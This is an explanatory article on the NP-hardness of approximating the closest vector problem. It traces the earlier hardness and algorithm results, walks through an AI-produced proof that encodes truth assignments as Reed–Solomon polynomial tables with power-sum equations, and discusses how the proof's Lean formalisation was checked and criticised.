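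Moshkovitz and Ran Raz found a construction that avoids this growth. Its soundness error can be as small as $1/N^c$ while the graph stays of polynomial size. However, the number of labels grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$, and the lattice grows with the number of labels. To keep the whole instance polynomial, $1/\varepsilon$ can be at most a power of $\log N$, which is a smaller gap than Dinur and colleagues already had.

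Nobody has shown that so many labels are necessary. If the right-hand vertices have $k$ possible labels, labelling them at random satisfies about $1/k$ of the edges, so an error of $\varepsilon$ requires at least $1/\varepsilon$ labels. In 1993, Bellare, Goldwasser, Lund and Russell proposed the Sliding Scale Conjecture, which states that a number of labels polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ is enough, even when $\varepsilon$ is polynomially small and the checker reads only a constant number of symbols.

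Researchers had come close to this. *Polynomially Low Error PCPs with polyloglog n Queries via Modular Composition* (2015) achieved a polynomially small error, but its checker reads a number of symbols that grows as a power of $\log\log n$. The techniques in *Near Optimal Alphabet-Soundness Tradeoff PCPs* (2024) stop at an error of one over a power of $\log n$, and its authors wrote that these techniques have "no bearing on the sliding scale conjecture". In November 2025, *SVPp is NP-Hard for all p>2* still had to assume the conjecture to obtain a polynomial factor for a related lattice problem.

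Low expectations may also help explain why the record stood for so long. Peikert said on Security Cryptography Whatever that, before the announcement, he would have guessed that CVP was probably not NP-hard at even a tiny polynomial factor. He also called the older proof a great result but "pretty hard to follow", which may have discouraged others from building on it.

### Polynomial factors under the Projection Games Conjecture

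Moshkovitz proposed a version of the Sliding Scale Conjecture for Label Cover in 2012. Her Projection Games Conjecture states that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that, for every $\varepsilon \ge 1/N^c$, a fast reduction turns 3SAT formulas of size $n$ into Label Cover instances with

- size $N = n^{1+o(1)} \cdot \mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon)$, where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero;
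- an alphabet of size $\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon)$;
- soundness error $\varepsilon$.

The assumption differs from what she and Raz had proved only in the size of the alphabet. With $\varepsilon = 1/N^c$, the number of labels is polynomial, so Arora's reduction produces a lattice of polynomial rank with a polynomial gap. CVP is then NP-hard to approximate within some fixed power of the rank. Under the same assumption, Mukhopadhyay proved the conjecture that Dinur and colleagues had made about Super-SAT. This gave the same hardness result for CVP, which Mukhopadhyay extended to the nearest codeword problem.

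Neither paper gives a value for the power, but both showed that proving one missing fact about PCPs would be enough. Moshkovitz noted that the best algorithms known for Label Cover were consistent with her conjecture, and Irit Dinur and David Steurer had already proved a weaker version of it. Mukhopadhyay thought the assumption could be removed by proving either the conjecture or the hardness of Super-SAT directly, but OpenAI's proof used neither approach.

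### The ceiling at about $\sqrt{n}$

While these results raised the hardness factor, others showed where it would probably have to stop. These other results were ways to prove that a target is far from a lattice. Jeffrey Lagarias, Hendrik Lenstra and Claus-Peter Schnorr found short proofs of this for a gap of $n^{1.5}$, and Wojciech Banaszczyk improved the gap to $n$.

Oded Goldreich and Shafi Goldwasser reached a gap of about $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ by replacing the written proof with a conversation between a checker and a prover with unlimited computing power. The checker secretly picks either a random lattice point or a random lattice point shifted by the target, moves it randomly within a fixed radius, and asks the prover which kind it was. If the target is far from the lattice, the two sets of possible points do not overlap, so the prover can always answer correctly. If the target is close,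 the sets overlap, and the prover sometimes has to guess.

Aharonov and Regev (2005), in *Lattice Problems in NP ∩ coNP*, found a written proof that works at a constant times $\sqrt{n}$. It uses the dual lattice, the set of points whose inner product with every lattice point is a whole number. The certificate is a list of polynomially many dual vectors $w_1, \dots, w_N$, which define the function

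$$f_W(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\left(2\pi \langle x, w_i\rangle\right).$$

At a lattice point every inner product is a whole number, so every cosine is 1 and so is $f_W$. Scale the lattice so that "far" means farther than $\sqrt{n}$ and "near" means within 1/100. For a far target, a suitable random list of dual vectors makes $f_W$ almost zero there. The checker makes three tests:

1. The value of $f_W$ at the target is below 1/2.
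2. Every $w_i$ belongs to the dual lattice.
3. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix $WW^T$, where $W$ has the $w_i$ as its columns, is at most $3N$. This prevents $f_W$ from falling too quickly as $x$ moves away from a lattice point.

Any list that passes the second and third tests has $f_W \ge 1 - 6\pi^2/10{,}000 > 0.99$ everywhere within 1/100 of the lattice. Such a list fails the first test when the target is near. The checker can run all three tests quickly, but finding a good list appears to be hard, so the method does not give a fast algorithm for CVP.

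Suppose now that GapCVP were NP-hard at this factor. The consequence that NP equals coNP follows in five steps:

1. Take any unsatisfiable 3SAT formula. The supposed reduction turns it into a lattice and a target that is far from the lattice.
2. By Aharonov and Regev's theorem, some short certificate proves that the target is far.
3. Anyone who has the formula and the certificate can run the reduction again and check the certificate against the result. The certificate is therefore a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable.
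4. No certificate can do this for a satisfiable formula, because the reduction turns it into a near target, and near targets fail the tests. So 3SAT is in coNP.
5. Every problem in NP reduces to 3SAT, so every problem in NP is in coNP. Exchanging yes and no answers gives the reverse inclusion, and the two classes are equal.

Aharonov and Regev also closed a possible loophole. A more general kind of reduction may query a GapCVP solver many times, including about targets that are neither near nor far, which the far-target certificates do not cover. But a nearby lattice point proves that a target is within a given distance without any promise, so the proof can include either a lattice point or a far-target certificate for every query.

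The ceiling is conditional, because nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ. It also did not rule out NP-hardness at any smaller power of $n$. Aharonov and Regev speculated that $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ might be "where the NP-hardness is manifested". Song's August 2026 proof of hardness for every fixed exponent below 1/2 supports that guess.

### What fast algorithms achieve

Fast algorithms for CVP guarantee only factors that are close to exponential in $n$. Babai's method works with the part of each basis vector that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, written $\tilde b_i$. Dadush, Regev and Stephens-Davidowitz (2014), in *On the Closest Vector Problem with a Distance Guarantee*, give its approximation factor as

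$$\max_{1 \le i \le n} \frac{\sqrt{\|\tilde b_1\|^2 + \dots + \|\tilde b_i\|^2}}{\|\tilde b_i\|}.$$

The factor is large if the perpendicular parts shrink quickly along the basis. The LLL algorithm, with its usual settings, ensures that each part's squared length is at least half the previous one's. The sum under the root is then less than $2^i$ times $\|\tilde b_i\|^2$, which gives the factor $2^{n/2}$. A better basis would give a smaller factor, but Dadush and colleagues noted that nobody knew whether every lattice has a basis that makes the factor polynomial, even ignoring the time needed to find it.

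Schnorr improved the guarantee in 1987 to $2^{O(n(\log\log n)^2/\log n)}$. Ajtai, Ravi Kumar and D. Sivakumar reached $2^{O(n\log\log n/\log n)}$ in 2001 with a randomised algorithm. Both improvements are small because $\log\log n/\log n$ shrinks slowly, from about 0.33 at rank 1,000 to 0.22 at rank one million.

For any polynomial factor, the best algorithms that Dadush and colleagues could cite take time exponential in $n$, just as exact algorithms do.

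Fast algorithms do much better for codes. Gao cites a method by Noga Alon, Rina Panigrahy and Sergey Yekhanin that approximates the nearest codeword within a factor of $O(n/\log n)$, where $n$ is the length of the code. If the problem were NP-hard to approximate within that factor, P would therefore equal NP.

For CVP in Euclidean distance, this was the position in July 2026:

| Approximation factor | Status in July 2026 | Basis |
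|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | NP-hard | van Emde Boas |
| Every constant | NP-hard | Arora, Babai, Stern and Sweedyk |
| $n^{a/\log\log n}$, for some $a > 0$ | NP-hard | Dinur and colleagues |
| $n^c$, for some small fixed $c > 0$ | NP-hard if the Projection Games Conjecture holds; otherwise unknown | Moshkovitz; Mukhopadhyay |
| Larger powers of $n$, up to about $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ | Unknown | – |
| About $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ to $\sqrt{n}$ | Interactive proofs for NO cases; NP-hardness unlikely | Goldreich and Goldwasser |
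| From a constant times $\sqrt{n}$ up to near-exponential factors | Not NP-hard unless NP = coNP; no fast algorithm known | Aharonov and Regev |
| $2^{O(n\log\log n/\log n)}$ | Fast randomised algorithm | Ajtai, Kumar and Sivakumar |
| $2^{O(n(\log\log n)^2/\log n)}$ | Fast deterministic algorithm | Schnorr |
| $2^{n/2}$ | Fast deterministic algorithm | LLL with Babai's method |

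## How does the published proof work?

The published proof turns a 3SAT formula into a lattice and a target in three steps:

$$\text{3SAT} \;\to\; \text{binary linear equations} \;\to\; \text{nearest codeword} \;\to\; \text{Euclidean CVP}$$

The unknowns in the equations are bits, and a solution is light if few of them are 1. A satisfiable formula produces equations with a light solution, while an unsatisfiable one produces equations whose solutions, if any, all contain far more 1s. Creating this gap is the new part of the proof, and nearly all the work goes into it. The remaining steps carry the gap over to codes and then to lattices. Peikert, who considered the proof highly original, said on Security Cryptography Whatever that the reduction from nearest codeword to CVP was very simple and already known.

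According to OpenAI's notes, the gap is hard to create because of cancellation. A natural approach is to add a penalty for each broken clause, but combinations with unintended whole-number coefficients can cancel the penalties without satisfying the formula. Another approach is to multiply an instance with a small gap by itself repeatedly. This increases the instance's size along with the gap, and reaching a polynomial gap takes so many rounds that the size is no longer polynomial. The published construction instead builds its solutions from polynomials, because algebra strictly limits how polynomials can cancel.

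### A truth assignment as a polynomial

A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements that allows division by every element except zero. The proof uses a field with $q = 2^e$ elements. In such a field, $1 + 1 = 0$, so addition and subtraction are the same operation. The field with four elements, for example, consists of $0$, $1$, $w$ and $w+1$, where $w^2 = w+1$, so $w^3 = w(w+1) = 1$.

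The construction assigns each of the formula's $m$ variables a different element of the field, called its anchor. For each truth assignment, exactly one polynomial of degree less than $m$ equals 1 at the anchors of the true variables and 0 at the anchors of the false ones.

Suppose a formula has two variables, with anchors 0 and 1 in the four-element field. The assignment (1, 0) corresponds to the polynomial $X+1$, which is 1 at the anchor 0 and 0 at the anchor 1. The construction records the polynomial's values only at the elements that are not anchors, the evaluation points. Here these are $w$ and $w+1$:

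| Assignment | Polynomial | Value at $w$ | Value at $w+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| (1, 0) | $X+1$ | $w+1$ | $w$ |
| (0, 1) | $X$ | $w$ | $w+1$ |
| (1, 1) | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ |

This is a Reed–Solomon encoding of the assignment, so if the field is much larger than $m$, changing one variable changes the recorded value at almost every point. In the example, any two assignments differ at both evaluation points.

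### Tables of bits

To store these values as bits, the construction uses a table with one row for each evaluation point and one column for each element of the field. A 1 in row $p$ and column $v$ means that the polynomial takes the value $v$ at $p$. The table for the assignment (1, 0) is:

| Point | Column $0$ | Column $1$ | Column $w$ | Column $w+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
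| $w+1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row uses $q$ bits to represent a single value, far more than it needs, but this makes the number of 1s a measure of how far a solution departs from the intended form. A single polynomial puts one 1 in each row, while a mixture of many polynomials usually puts many.

This is the global table. The construction also gives each clause one table for each way of setting its variables that makes the clause true, so a clause with three different variables has seven tables. In the intended solution, the clause table that matches the truth assignment is a copy of the global table, and the clause's other tables contain only zeros.

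Suppose the formula consists of the single clause $x_1 \lor x_2$, which has two parts instead of three to keep the example small. The clause has one table for each of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), but none for (0, 0), because that assignment makes the clause false. With the global table, there are four tables of eight bits each, or 32 bits. The intended solution for (1, 0) has two 1s in the global table and two in the clause table for (1, 0).

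The reduction never fills in the tables. It only writes down equations for their bits.

### The equations

Every row of the global table must contain an odd number of 1s. Without this rule, tables full of zeros would solve the equations for every formula. Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Polynomial-Factor Deterministic NP-Hardness for SVP*, point out that the rule guarantees at least one nonzero entry at every evaluation point, which the soundness proof depends on.

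Each clause's tables must also add up to the global table, position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. So wherever the global table has a 1, an odd number of that clause's tables must have a 1 too.

These two rules do not yet involve polynomials. For that, the construction uses power sums. Let $T(p,v)$ be the bit in row $p$ and column $v$ of some table. The $j$-th power sum of row $p$ is

$$S_j(p) = \sum_v T(p,v)\, v^j,$$

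where $v^0$ counts as 1 even if $v = 0$. In other words, the sum takes every column that holds a 1, raises its label to the power $j$ and adds the results. The equations require that, for every table and every $j$ up to a fixed limit, the numbers $S_j(p)$ are the values of a polynomial of degree at most $mj$. If a row has a single 1, in the column $Q(p)$ for an assignment's polynomial $Q$, then $S_j(p) = Q(p)^j$, which meets the requirement.

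One power is not enough to identify the columns. At the point $w$, the three assignments that satisfy $x_1 \lor x_2$ have the values $w+1$, $w$ and 1. The forbidden assignment (0, 0) has the value 0. A row with 1s in the first three columns has almost the same power sums as a row with a single 1 in column 0:

| Columns containing a 1 | $S_0$ | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$, $w$ and $w+1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
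| $0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference appears only in the cubes. This resembles the trick in Super-SAT, where several permitted assignments combined to look like a forbidden one. Higher powers make the imitation detectable. Hair and Sahai note that earlier hardness proofs for Reed–Solomon decoding and for SVP also used power sums.

The last set of equations ties each clause table to its own bits. Suppose a table belongs to a way of satisfying a clause in which variable $i$, with anchor $a_i$, has the bit $\beta_i$. The construction replaces each column label $v$ by a shifted value and takes power sums again:

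$$\sum_v T(p,v)\left(\frac{v-\beta_i}{p-a_i}\right)^j.$$

For every $j$ up to the same limit, these sums must be the values of a polynomial of degree at most $(m-1)j$. The construction leaves the anchors out of the tables because this formula would divide by zero there.

If the table contains a single polynomial $Q$ whose value at the anchor $a_i$ is the right bit $\beta_i$, then $Q(X) - \beta_i$ is zero at $X = a_i$, so it is divisible by $X - a_i$. The quotient has lower degree, and the equations hold. In the example, the table for (1, 0) contains $X+1$. For the first variable, subtracting the bit 1 and dividing by $X$ leaves the constant 1.

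Now suppose that $Q$ has the wrong bit at the anchor. If the equation for $j = 1$ still held, some low-degree polynomial $g$ would satisfy

$$Q(p) - \beta_i = (p - a_i)\,g(p)$$

at every evaluation point. Two low-degree polynomials that agree at that many points are identical, so the equation would also hold at $X = a_i$. The right side is zero there, which means that $Q(a_i)$ would equal $\beta_i$ after all.

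This argument works only if the number of evaluation points is much larger than the degree of the polynomials. The four-element field is too small, because a polynomial of degree 1 can match any values at two points. The actual construction uses a very large field.

### Why the equations are linear

The power-sum equations contain high powers, but only of column labels and evaluation points, which are fixed elements of the field. The unknown bits appear only to the first power. According to OpenAI's notes, neither the assignment's polynomial nor any root of a polynomial is an unknown.

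The requirement that a list of values come from a low-degree polynomial is also linear. For example, four values at the four elements of the example field come from a polynomial of degree at most 2 exactly when they add up to zero. The values of $X+1$ at 0, 1, $w$ and $w+1$ are 1, 0, $w+1$ and $w$, which add up to zero. The values of $X^3$ are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 1.

Each element of a field with $2^e$ elements can be written as a string of $e$ bits, so each equation in the field splits into $e$ equations over bits. Together, these form one large system of binary linear equations, and finding the solution with the fewest 1s is a syndrome decoding problem.

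The notes also describe an earlier, more complicated version of the argument. It used a field with a prime number of elements, and its tables contained positive and negative whole numbers. Each entry recorded the values of the assignment's polynomial at four points. This version also gives a complete construction, but the published one replaces the whole numbers with bits, so cancellation depends only on whether a number of 1s is odd or even.

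### Why a satisfying assignment gives a light solution

Given a satisfying assignment, the proof fills the global table with the values of the assignment's polynomial $Q$. For each clause, it copies the global table into the table that matches the assignment and leaves the others at zero. A matching table exists because the assignment makes every clause true.

Each row of the global table then has exactly one 1, an odd number. For each clause, one copy and several empty tables add up to the global table. The power sums are the values of the powers of $Q$. The shifted power sums are the values of the powers of $(Q(X)-\beta_i)/(X-a_i)$. This quotient is a polynomial because $Q$ has the correct bit at the anchor. The empty tables have power sums of zero, which also satisfy the equations.

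With $\ell$ clauses, the solution has one 1 per evaluation point in the global table and one in the selected table of each clause. The total number of 1s is

$$R = (\ell+1)(q-m).$$

In the example, this is $2 \times 2 = 4$. The reduction can calculate $R$ without determining whether a satisfying assignment exists, because $R$ depends only on the number of clauses, the number of variables and the size of the field.

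### What the soundness proof has to show

For soundness, the proof recovers a satisfying assignment from any solution with at most $4n^{1/200}R$ ones, where $n$ is the total number of bits in the tables. An unsatisfiable formula has no satisfying assignment, so every solution of its equations must have more ones than that bound.

A solution within the limit need not have the intended form. In the example, adding the intended solutions for all three satisfying assignments gives another solution, with twelve 1s instead of four. Each row of its global table has three 1s, still an odd number. The proof has to extract a single assignment from mixtures like this one without assuming any orderly relationship among the rows.

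Song's *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector Within $n^{1/8-\epsilon}$* lists the sizes the published proof uses. As before, $N$ is the sum of 100, the formula's written length, its number of variables and its number of clauses.

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Cutoff for the number of 1s in a row | $N^4$ |
| Highest power in the power sums | $N^{30}$ |
| Elements in the field, $q$ | about $N^{200}$ |
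| Bits in all the tables, $n$ | about $N^{401}$ |

### Most rows have few 1s

With these sizes, $n^{1/200}$ is slightly more than $N^2$, and $R$ is at most $N$ times the number of evaluation points. A solution within the limit therefore averages at most about $4N^3$ ones per evaluation point, counting all the tables together.

A row is crowded if it has more than $N^4$ ones. If a twentieth of the rows in some table were crowded, that table alone would average more than $N^4/20$ ones per evaluation point. Because $N$ is greater than 100, this exceeds the roughly $4N^3$ available, so in every table, fewer than one row in twenty is crowded. This argument applies Markov's inequality, which limits how many items in a collection can lie far above the average.

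The proof discards the crowded rows of each table separately, which OpenAI highlights in its notes as an important choice. Requiring one set of rows to be uncrowded in every table would multiply the losses by the number of tables, so the field would have to be larger to compensate.

### Recovering the columns from the power sums

The proof next uses the power sums to find which columns contain 1s. It does this with a Hankel matrix, a square matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ depends only on $i+j$. Here that entry is the power sum $S_{i+j}$, with rows and columns numbered from zero.

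Take a row with two 1s, in columns 1 and $w$ of the four-element field. Its power sums are $S_0 = 0$, $S_1 = w+1$, $S_2 = w$ and $S_3 = 0$. Now look for a rule that expresses each power sum in terms of the two before it:

$$\begin{aligned} S_2 &= c_0 S_0 + c_1 S_1,\\ S_3 &= c_0 S_1 + c_1 S_2. \end{aligned}$$

The coefficients on the right form the Hankel matrix. The solution is $c_1 = w+1$ and $c_0 = w$, and these coefficients define the polynomial

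$$Y^2 + (w+1)Y + w = (Y+1)(Y+w).$$

Its roots are 1 and $w$, the two columns that contained 1s. In an exposition of Song's later proof, Gao illustrates the same algebra by decoding BCH codes, which are closely related to Reed–Solomon codes.

The soundness proof does this calculation for all rows of a table at once. The power sums are now polynomials in a variable $X$ that stands for the evaluation point. Let $h$ be the largest number of 1s in any uncrowded row, which is at most $N^4$. The proof then forms the $h \times h$ Hankel matrix.

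Solving the equations requires the matrix to have a nonzero determinant. In a row with exactly $h$ ones, the determinant is the square of the product of the differences between every pair of occupied columns. This follows from a standard formula for Vandermonde matrices, whose entries are successive powers of a list of numbers. The occupied columns are all different, so the product is not zero. In an uncrowded row with fewer than $h$ ones, the determinant is zero.

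The determinant is a polynomial in $X$ of degree at most $mh(h-1)$, which is less than $N^9$. A nonzero polynomial has no more roots than its degree, so fewer than $N^9$ of the uncrowded rows can have fewer than $h$ ones. The table has about $N^{200}$ rows, so almost all the uncrowded rows have exactly $h$ ones. The power-sum equations force this pattern on a solution that started out as an arbitrary collection of bits.

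Solving the equations gives a single polynomial $G(Y)$ whose coefficients are fractions of polynomials in $X$. Substituting almost any uncrowded evaluation point for $X$ gives a polynomial whose roots are the occupied columns in that row. The roots of $G$ itself are functions $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_h$ of $X$, and they reproduce the power sums:

$$S_j(X) = \alpha_1^j + \alpha_2^j + \dots + \alpha_h^j \qquad \text{for every } j \text{ up to } N^{30}.$$

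If the solution has the intended form, the global table's only root is the polynomial of the satisfying assignment. In the mixture of three solutions above, the intended roots are the polynomials $X+1$, $X$ and $1$.

The roots need not be polynomials. In ordinary algebra, for example, the equation $Y^2 = X$ has polynomial coefficients, but its root $\sqrt{X}$ is not a polynomial. The proof therefore works in a larger number system that contains the roots of all the tables.

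The proof first verifies these formulas at individual evaluation points, then extends them to identities between polynomials. This extension works if the number of suitable points exceeds the degrees involved. According to Song, the published proof requires $2m\kappa^2 T$ points, where $\kappa$ is the cutoff and $T$ is the highest power. This is at most $2N^{39}$, a tiny fraction of the points available.

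### Reading the bits at the anchors

Each clause table now has its own set of roots. The next step shows that these roots take the right bits at the anchors. Let $\alpha$ be a root of a table in which variable $i$ has the bit $\beta_i$, and define

$$y = \frac{\alpha - \beta_i}{X - a_i}.$$

If $\alpha$ did not equal $\beta_i$ at the anchor, $y$ would have a pole there, as a fraction does when its denominator becomes zero. The shifted power sums are the sums of the powers of $y$ over all the roots of the table, and the equations make these sums polynomials, which have no poles.

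That is enough for a table with one root, because $y$ then equals the first shifted power sum. With several roots, the poles might cancel. Suppose a table has two roots, with shifted values $1/X$ and $1/X + 1$. Their sum is 1, because the two copies of $1/X$ cancel, and the sum of their squares is also 1. But the sum of their cubes is $1/X^2 + 1/X + 1$, which has a pole at zero.

The proof shows that no such cancellation can persist through all the powers up to $N^{30}$. It measures the strength of a pole with a valuation. The valuation of a function at an anchor counts how many times $X - a_i$ divides it, and is negative if the function has a pole there. Some roots have fractional valuations, just as $\sqrt{X}$ behaves like half a factor of $X$. Since a table has at most $N^4$ roots, any pole in $y$ has strength at least $1/N^4$.

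If $y$ had a pole, raising $y$ to a power close to $N^{30}$ would increase the pole's strength to about $N^{26}$ or more. The inverse of a Vandermonde matrix expresses this high power as a combination of consecutive shifted power sums. Those sums have no poles, and the coefficients can contribute only poles of limited strength. For a high enough power, the pole would be stronger than any the coefficients can contribute, so $y$ has no pole. Therefore, $\alpha$ equals $\beta_i$ at the anchor.

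A root that is not a polynomial can have more than one value at an anchor, which makes "equals" ambiguous. In ordinary algebra, for example, $\sqrt{X}$ can be either 1 or −1 at $X = 1$. For each variable, the proof therefore fixes one way of evaluating all the roots at the corresponding anchor and uses it in every clause.

### One root satisfies every clause

The global table has at least one root. Every row of the table has an odd number of 1s, so its zeroth power sum is 1. That sum equals the number of roots modulo 2, so the number of roots is odd and cannot be zero.

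The tables of any one clause add up to the global table, so for every power $j$, the $j$-th powers of the roots of all these tables, including the global one, add up to zero. Roots that appear an even number of times cancel out, leaving only those that appear an odd number of times. If one root were left over, the zeroth power sum would be 1. If two were left over, the zeroth power sum would be zero, but the first would not, because the roots are different. A Vandermonde matrix extends this argument to any number of leftover roots, as long as there are enough powers. There are at most $9N^4$ roots and more than $N^{30}$ powers, so no roots can be left over.

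Every root of the global table therefore appears in at least one of the clause's own tables. This is true for each clause, so any single global root $\alpha$ appears in at least one table for every clause. Each of these tables comes with bits that make its clause true.

The last step is to show that the bits from different clauses agree. Suppose two clauses share a variable, and one table gives it the bit 0 while the other gives it 1. By the previous step, $\alpha$ would have to equal both 0 and 1 at that variable's anchor, which is impossible. The bits therefore form one truth assignment that satisfies every clause.

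The proof needs only one global root, so it does not matter how many other polynomials the solution contains. A solution within the limit cannot include a forbidden assignment, because that assignment's polynomial would have to appear in one of the clause's tables, and every one of those tables requires bits at the anchors that differ from the assignment's.

### From the equations to a code and a lattice

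The reduction now has a system of binary equations. Standard elimination either finds a solution $u$, which is generally not light, or shows that no solution exists. A satisfiable formula would have given a solution, so if there is none, the formula is unsatisfiable and the reduction outputs a fixed NO instance.

Otherwise, the reduction sets the right-hand side of every equation to zero, and the solutions of the new system form a binary linear code. As always in syndrome decoding, the smallest number of 1s in any solution of the original system equals the Hamming distance from $u$ to the nearest codeword.

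To turn the code into a lattice, take all vectors of whole numbers whose pattern of even and odd coordinates is a codeword, with 0 for even and 1 for odd. For the code with codewords 00000, 11100, 00111 and 11011, one basis of this lattice is

$$(1,1,1,0,0),\quad (0,0,1,1,1),\quad (0,2,0,0,0),\quad (0,0,2,0,0),\quad (0,0,0,0,2).$$

The first two vectors are codewords, and the other three allow coordinates to change by even numbers. The word 11110 becomes the target (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). The nearest codeword, 11100, differs from the word in one place, and the nearest lattice point to the target is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), at distance 1. The word 10010 differs from its nearest codewords in two places, and its target is at distance $\sqrt{2}$ from the lattice.

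The same relationship holds for every code. In each coordinate where a lattice point and the target have different parities, they differ by an odd number, which adds at least 1 to the squared distance. Where the parities agree, a suitable lattice point can match the target exactly. The squared distance from the target to the lattice therefore equals the number of 1s in the lightest solution.

This gives the two cases of GapCVP. Let $r$ be $\sqrt{R}$ rounded up to a whole number. If the formula is satisfiable, the distance is at most $\sqrt{R}$, and hence at most $r$. If it is unsatisfiable, the squared distance is greater than $4n^{1/200}R$. Rounding up less than doubles the square root, so $r^2$ is at most $4R$. Therefore

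$$\operatorname{dist}(u,L)^2 > 4n^{1/200}R \ge n^{1/200}r^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \operatorname{dist}(u,L) > n^{1/400}\,r.$$

The factor of 4 in the soundness proof is there to absorb this rounding.

### Where the exponents and the enormous rank come from

The number of bits in the tables is the number of tables times the number of rows and columns in each. There are at most $1 + 8\ell$ tables by OpenAI's count, and each has fewer than $q$ rows and exactly $q$ columns. With $q$ about $N^{200}$, this gives

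$$n \approx N \cdot N^{200} \cdot N^{200} = N^{401},$$

up to a constant factor. The exact bound in the notes is $40N^{401}$. This number is the length of the code and also the rank of the lattice.

The exponent $1/200$ for codes comes from comparing this length with the gap. The soundness proof works for solutions with about $N^2$ times as many 1s as the intended one. Up to $N$ tables have a 1 in each intended row, so these solutions average up to about $N^3$ ones per evaluation point, below the cutoff of $N^4$. A factor of $N^2$ is roughly the 200th root of $N^{401}$, so the gap is $n^{1/200}$ in terms of the code's length $n$. Converting the number of 1s to Euclidean distance takes a square root, so the gap for lattices is $n^{1/400}$. Song and others have since found better parameters.

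Since $N$ is always greater than 100, the field has more than about $10^{400}$ elements. A single table contains about $q^2$ bits, so the rank is above roughly $10^{800}$ even for the shortest formula. A square basis of that rank has more than $10^{1600}$ entries. For example, a formula with 300 variables, 1,000 clauses and a written length of 10,000 has $N = 11{,}400$, and its lattice has a rank of more than $10^{1600}$.

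Doubling $N$ multiplies the estimate $N^{401}$ by $2^{401}$, or about $5 \times 10^{120}$. That factor does not depend on the formula's size, so the growth is polynomial.

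## How was the result checked, and what was criticised?

OpenAI published a machine-checkable proof of each of the ten results, including the lattice theorem. Specialists have since read the written version of the lattice proof, and other researchers have rebuilt large parts of it to prove their own theorems. After the release, critics objected to missing citations in two other chapters and to OpenAI not saying how many problems the model had failed to solve. These complaints did not concern the correctness of the lattice proof.

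### What a Lean certificate establishes

Lean turns a finished proof into one long formal expression, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The proof therefore cannot leave out steps for readers to fill in, as proofs written for people do. noze points out that the check is the same whether a mathematician, a student or a language model wrote the proof. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, adds in a talk titled *Lean* that users can export a proof and have other programs check it independently.

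This kind of checking has already exposed mistakes in the field. In *Verification of NP-hardness Reduction Functions for Exact Lattice Problems* (2023), Kreuzer and Nipkow used Isabelle, a similar system, to check reductions to the exact closest and shortest vector problems, with length measured by the largest coordinate. They found and had to correct several problems in the published proofs.

Lean lets an author postpone or avoid a proof, but these shortcuts are visible in the code. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing step, so everything built on that step remains unproved. An author can also assume what needs proving by declaring it as a new axiom. The command `native_decide` makes a proof rely partly on Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. The company noze found none of the three in the ten main files. According to the repository's metadata, the proofs use only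 the three axioms standard in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

The word `sorry` does appear elsewhere in the repository, in files meant for a checking program called Comparator. Each of these files states a theorem and leaves the proof blank, and Comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, users still have to trust several things, including the kernel and the sandbox that stops the submitted file from interfering with the check. An optional setting runs a second kernel as well, and the result is then reliable if either kernel is correct.

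### What a reader still has to compare

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. A person has to compare the two, as both noze and SiliconANGLE stressed. If the theorem is mistranslated, a valid proof of the wrong statement still passes every test.

A small error in the formal statement of the lattice theorem could change what it proves. If someone types the factor as `n^(1/400)` without specifying real numbers in the exponent, Lean may treat 1/400 as whole-number division, which rounds down to 0. The factor then becomes $n^0 = 1$, and the statement covers only the exact problem, which van Emde Boas proved hard in 1981. Mathlib also measures the distance between two lists of real numbers by their largest coordinate difference by default, so the author has to specify Euclidean distance explicitly. These examples are hypothetical, but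 a reader of the formal statement should look for errors like them.

The repository's index of statements to compare gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", which indicates that AI agents had done the reviewing at the time of release.

### Does the certificate cover the running time?

The theorem requires the reduction to run in polynomial time. Without this requirement, the theorem would show nothing about the difficulty of lattice problems, because the reduction could solve the formula itself. It could try every assignment of true and false to find out whether the formula is satisfiable, and then output one of two fixed instances. For example, take the multiples of 4 on the number line as the lattice and let $r = 1$. The reduction outputs the target 0 for a satisfiable formula and the target 2 for an unsatisfiable one. The distances to the lattice are 0 and 2, and the rank is 1, so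 $n^{1/400} = 1$ and both conditions of the theorem hold.

A formal statement asserting only that a suitable translation exists would therefore be trivially true. A statement about the construction in Chapter 7 would be much more informative, even without the running time, because proving it would verify the difficult soundness argument. The description by noze does not specify which kind of statement was used for the lattice result or whether it includes the running time. OpenAI's announcement says only that the model formalised "each argument".

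Running time is awkward to express in Lean because two functions are equal if they always give the same output, so a slow sorting method and a fast one count as the same function. To prove anything about speed, an author must first define a model of a computer and describe the procedure as a program for it. In November 2025, Xue (2025) asked on the Lean community's forum whether there was an easy way to prove how long a Lean function runs. Xue had found Turing machines, a standard model of a computer, in Mathlib, but not the Cook–Levin theorem, on which NP-hardness proofs from 3SAT depend.

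This part of the theorem is much easier to check by hand than soundness. Finding the polynomial that defines the field, writing down the equations and solving them by elimination each take a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the formula's size.

### What specialists thought of the proof

Peikert discussed the lattice proof at length on Security Cryptography Whatever and called it "really original, really elegant". He had asked colleagues who work on the complexity of coding problems, and they knew of some related ideas but nothing quite like it. He also found it more direct than the earlier proof of almost-polynomial hardness.

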